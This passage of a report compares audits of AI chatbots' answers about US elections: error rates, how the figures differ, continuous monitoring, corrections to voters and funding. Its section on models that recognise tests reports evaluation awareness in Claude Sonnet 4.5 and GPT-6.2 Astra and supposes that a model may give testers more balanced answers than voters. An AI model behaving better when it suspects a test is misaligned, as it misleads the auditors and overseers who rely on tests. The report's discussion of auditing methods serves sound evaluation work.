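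States United tried to test personalisation with a Google account that had a history of visiting websites sceptical about elections. But it collected all 79 of the account's answers after Google had switched from written summaries to lists of links, so the test couldn't show whether the account's history would have changed the summaries.

### Why the 2026 audits reached different figures

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, reported the highest error rates. Its *Introducing NewsBench* says that the company gave four chatbots 3,136 prompts about news and politics. About 30 percent of all answers contained a factual error. The figure was nearly 36 percent for election questions, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

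| Audit | Main subject | Systems and answers | Who graded | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United | Basic voting questions and lists of candidates | ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries; 899 answers in two rounds | Researchers | 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google in autumn 2025; none in early 2026 |
| ISD | Detailed state voting rules and disputed claims | Six models; 2,400 answers | Analysts for the rules, a model for the claims | 12% of English answers about the rules outdated or false; another 16% incomplete |
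| Forum AI | News, politics and elections | Four chatbots; 12,542 answers | AI judges | About 30% overall; nearly 36% on elections |

The audits counted different things. Forum AI marked an answer wrong if it contained even one false date, number or attribution, so longer answers had more chances to fail. If each claim has a 98 percent chance of being right, an answer with three claims has a 6 percent chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 33 percent chance. Forum AI's AI judges agreed with its human experts only 86 percent of the time, so some of the errors may be the judges' own. But the judges found errors in only about 9 percent of ChatGPT's answers, so they can't have been failing good answers on a large scale.

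Forum AI also reports that 90 percent of election answers were flawed. That figure combines factual errors with partisan slant and poor sources, so it doesn't mean that 90 percent of the answers were false.

The difficulty of the questions differed too. In its first round, States United asked only how to register and when the primary and general elections were. ISD chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, and warns that its results don't represent the whole country. Forum AI's prompts on subjects relevant to voters covered public opinion, Iran and the economy as well as election procedures.

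States United found no errors in the 402 answers in its second round, but at least 79 of them contained only links and so made no claims that could be wrong. Missing information didn't count as an error, although ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about races for governor. Even if the other 323 answers were all independent, finding no errors in them would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.9 percent.

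The figures are closer when audits measure similar things. ISD found that 12 percent of English answers about voting rules were outdated or false, and IFPG found 13.9 percent for voting logistics in October. Across all subjects, IFPG found a clear factual error in only 5.1 percent of answers.

However, differences in subject don't explain everything. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports a later Forum AI study of eight models that found errors in almost 40 percent of election answers. The chatbots did worse on voting logistics than on candidates, so Forum AI's error rate for logistics was probably about three times IFPG's. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that AFP didn't report how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the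 chatbots did worse or Forum AI graded more strictly. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside evaluation.

The ranking of products varied less across audits than the error rates did. OpenAI's products did better than Anthropic's in the audits by ISD, IFPG and Forum AI. Good citations didn't reliably indicate accurate answers. In Forum AI's test, Claude had the best sources on average but still made an error in 41 percent of its answers. In ISD's audit, government websites supplied 95 percent of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38 percent of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. A lack of citations was a much better warning sign, since only a third of answers without them were complete.

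For studying correlated failure, the results for each question matter more than the averages. Every model in ISD's test gave an outdated answer in English or Spanish about mistakes on Pennsylvania's postal ballots. According to these answers, a ballot could be rejected for a missing or wrong date on the envelope, but a court had ruled that out in 2025. A voter who checked one assistant against another could easily have received the same wrong answer twice.

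The gap between the best and worst model also helps show where errors come from. In Arizona, no model got more than 70 percent of the answers right, and the worst was only 23 percentage points behind the best. ISD suggests that all of them had trouble finding up-to-date information. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30 to 83 percent, so the information was available and some models used it badly. Arizona's officials could therefore help most by improving their web pages, while voters in Ohio would gain more from choosing a better assistant. ISD offers its full data to researchers, who could use it to count how often each pair of models failed together.

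### Watching for changes

An audit describes the assistants only on the days it ran. Metaxa and Engler argue for continuous monitoring, in which software asks the same questions every day or week and saves the answers. Companies sometimes change their models without announcing it, and many answers disappear when the user closes the page. A model's answers also depend on the software around it and its memory of the user. Researchers can't find out now what an assistant would have told voters last month unless someone asked it then.

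The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* showed that large-scale monitoring was possible. It combined 573 questions with 22 variations in wording to make 12,606 questions, and put them to 12 models almost every day from July to November, for a total of about 16 million answers. Some questions depended on the news, but others had answers that should have stayed the same. When those answers changed, the likely cause was a change to the model rather than a campaign event. The study found both gradual drifts and sudden shifts, some of which matched no announced update.

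*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a current project that Metaxa works on. The project asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics and records when they refuse. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing passages about abortion medication while Texas was considering a bill on the subject. Its refusals returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove what caused the changes.

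AI Watchman measures only refusals. It could detect a change in them even if no user complained, but a model that repeats a passage about abortion medication without refusing may still give the wrong answer about the law.

How often a monitor runs determines which faults it can catch. Metaxa and Engler describe AI Watchman's checks as weekly, while the earlier paper describes them as biweekly. A weekly check has about a one in 28 chance of falling during a six-hour fault like the one that made Grok bring up South Africa. An election authority could ask ten fixed questions every hour to catch sudden faults, and a longer list every week to catch slow ones.

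Frequent checks also produce false alarms. AI Watchman groups its topics into 52 categories and tracks them for at least five combinations of system and language, or at least 260 sets of figures. If it flagged results that had only a 1 percent chance of occurring by accident, it would raise two or three false alarms in every round. Repeating the flagged questions immediately would remove most of these. Software can compare the answers, so that people grade only those that have changed and a small random sample of the rest.

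### Getting corrections to voters

An error can be reported too late to help anyone. Forum AI found that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania as election day, 3 November, a week after the real deadline. According to Infobae, AFP published the findings the day before the election. By then, voters who had relied on Gemini's answer could no longer request a postal ballot.

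An authority should therefore check what AI assistants say about each deadline several weeks before it falls, and arrange in advance how to publish corrections. Telling the AI company may fix later answers, but people who already have the wrong date have no reason to ask again. The correction has to reach them without going through an assistant, such as by local radio, text messages, posters, printed newspapers and letters from the election office. It should give the right date first, then say which product gave the wrong one and when.

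These routes reach many people who never saw the error and miss some who did. The authority should also correct any outdated official page that caused the mistake, then ask the assistants again.

It is useful to check assistants' answers more than once because answers about breaking news can improve quickly. In late October, AFP's fact-checkers debunked a video that falsely accused a Senate candidate in Texas of sexual misconduct. NewsGuard found that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation. When AFP asked later, after the claim had been widely debunked, the assistants cited professional fact-checkers. The answers improved only after people had checked the claim, and voters who asked early got the false version.

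### Checks that lead back to the same models

Many people check the news with the same tool that may have misled them. The Reuters Institute reports that 33 percent of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable. It found that this ranks especially high among uses of chatbots in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People in these places may also have few other sources they trust.

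One remedy is to show a link to an official source outside the generated answer, where the model can't change it. States United cites the example of Claude, which displays a banner for TurboVote, a voting service run by Democracy Works. But ChatGPT also relies on Democracy Works, so an error by that organization could reach users of both products. A telephone number for the local election office would be a more independent check, if people call it and someone answers.

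ISD describes language models as a primary tool for fact-checking on social media, and notes that journalists and election officials use them for research. So a reporter's claim and the newspaper's check of it may both rest on the same model.

Metaxa and Engler cite research in which standard models were poor fact-checkers but did much better with a database of human fact-checks. Such a database helps only with claims that someone has already investigated. The models ISD tested refuted about nine in ten false or misleading claims, but they did best on well-known stories about past election fraud. Only Grok refuted a claim about people collecting other voters' ballots in North Carolina.

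A newsroom can let its fact-checkers use a model to find documents but require them to base each verdict on a document they have read or a person they have spoken to. This takes longer, and they may still miss documents that the model leaves out of its results, so a colleague should search without a model when the claim is important.

### Models that recognise a test

Models were already recognising tests in 2025. When an automated auditor tried to get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to agree blindly with the auditor's political views, the model replied that it thought this was a test, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. It made such remarks or refused to continue about 13 percent of the time. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to suspicion of a test, the model behaved worse in some cases, but still at least as well as earlier models.

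OpenAI's November 2026 system card, a safety report published with a new model, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had warned that finding no failures in its tests didn't establish that the model would be reliable in other settings.

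Whether a model recognizes a test probably matters less for a question about a polling place than for one about political bias. A model that has no information about the new deadline can't supply it just because it recognizes a likely test, although it might search more carefully or add more warnings. On a political question, it could easily give a tester a more balanced answer than it would give a voter.

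Auditors can make their questions harder to recognise as tests by using voters' own wording, including spelling mistakes, and by sending them from ordinary accounts at irregular times. They can also ask each question in two forms, one neatly worded and one copied from a real conversation. If the neat version gets better answers, the model may have recognised it as a test, or the wording may just have been clearer. If both versions get the same answers, the model may have recognised both or neither.

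Answers that volunteers save from their everyday use avoid most of this problem, because the volunteers asked their questions for their own reasons. An auditor can compare these answers with those from the formal test. A large difference would be a reason to trust the formal test less, even if nobody could explain the difference.

### Who pays for the evidence

Checking assistants' answers about local affairs depends on people who attend meetings, read records and test water, and assistants may weaken the businesses that employ them. News outlets supplied 15 percent of the links in States United's second round. But in the Reuters Institute's survey, only 4 percent of people regularly click through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19 percent from search engines and 17 percent from social media. Much of that gap exists because fewer people use chatbots for news, but publishers could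 still lose many visits if chatbots replace search.

Any source of money could influence the evidence. AI companies can afford to fund reporting, but they would be funding people who expose their mistakes. A government can pay for reporters and audits, but officials might cut the money after an embarrassing story. Charities are freer to criticise both, although a grant may end before the next election. Subscriptions give a newspaper a direct reason to serve its readers, but a small town may have too few subscribers to pay for one reporter.

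Having several funders would make it harder for any one of them to stop the work. An AI company or a government could pay several years in advance into a fund, and a separate board could choose the reporters and auditors. The rules should let the auditors publish without the funders' approval. In the town, the utility could be required to pay for an annual water test, but the regulator should choose the laboratory, and the laboratory should send its results directly to residents.
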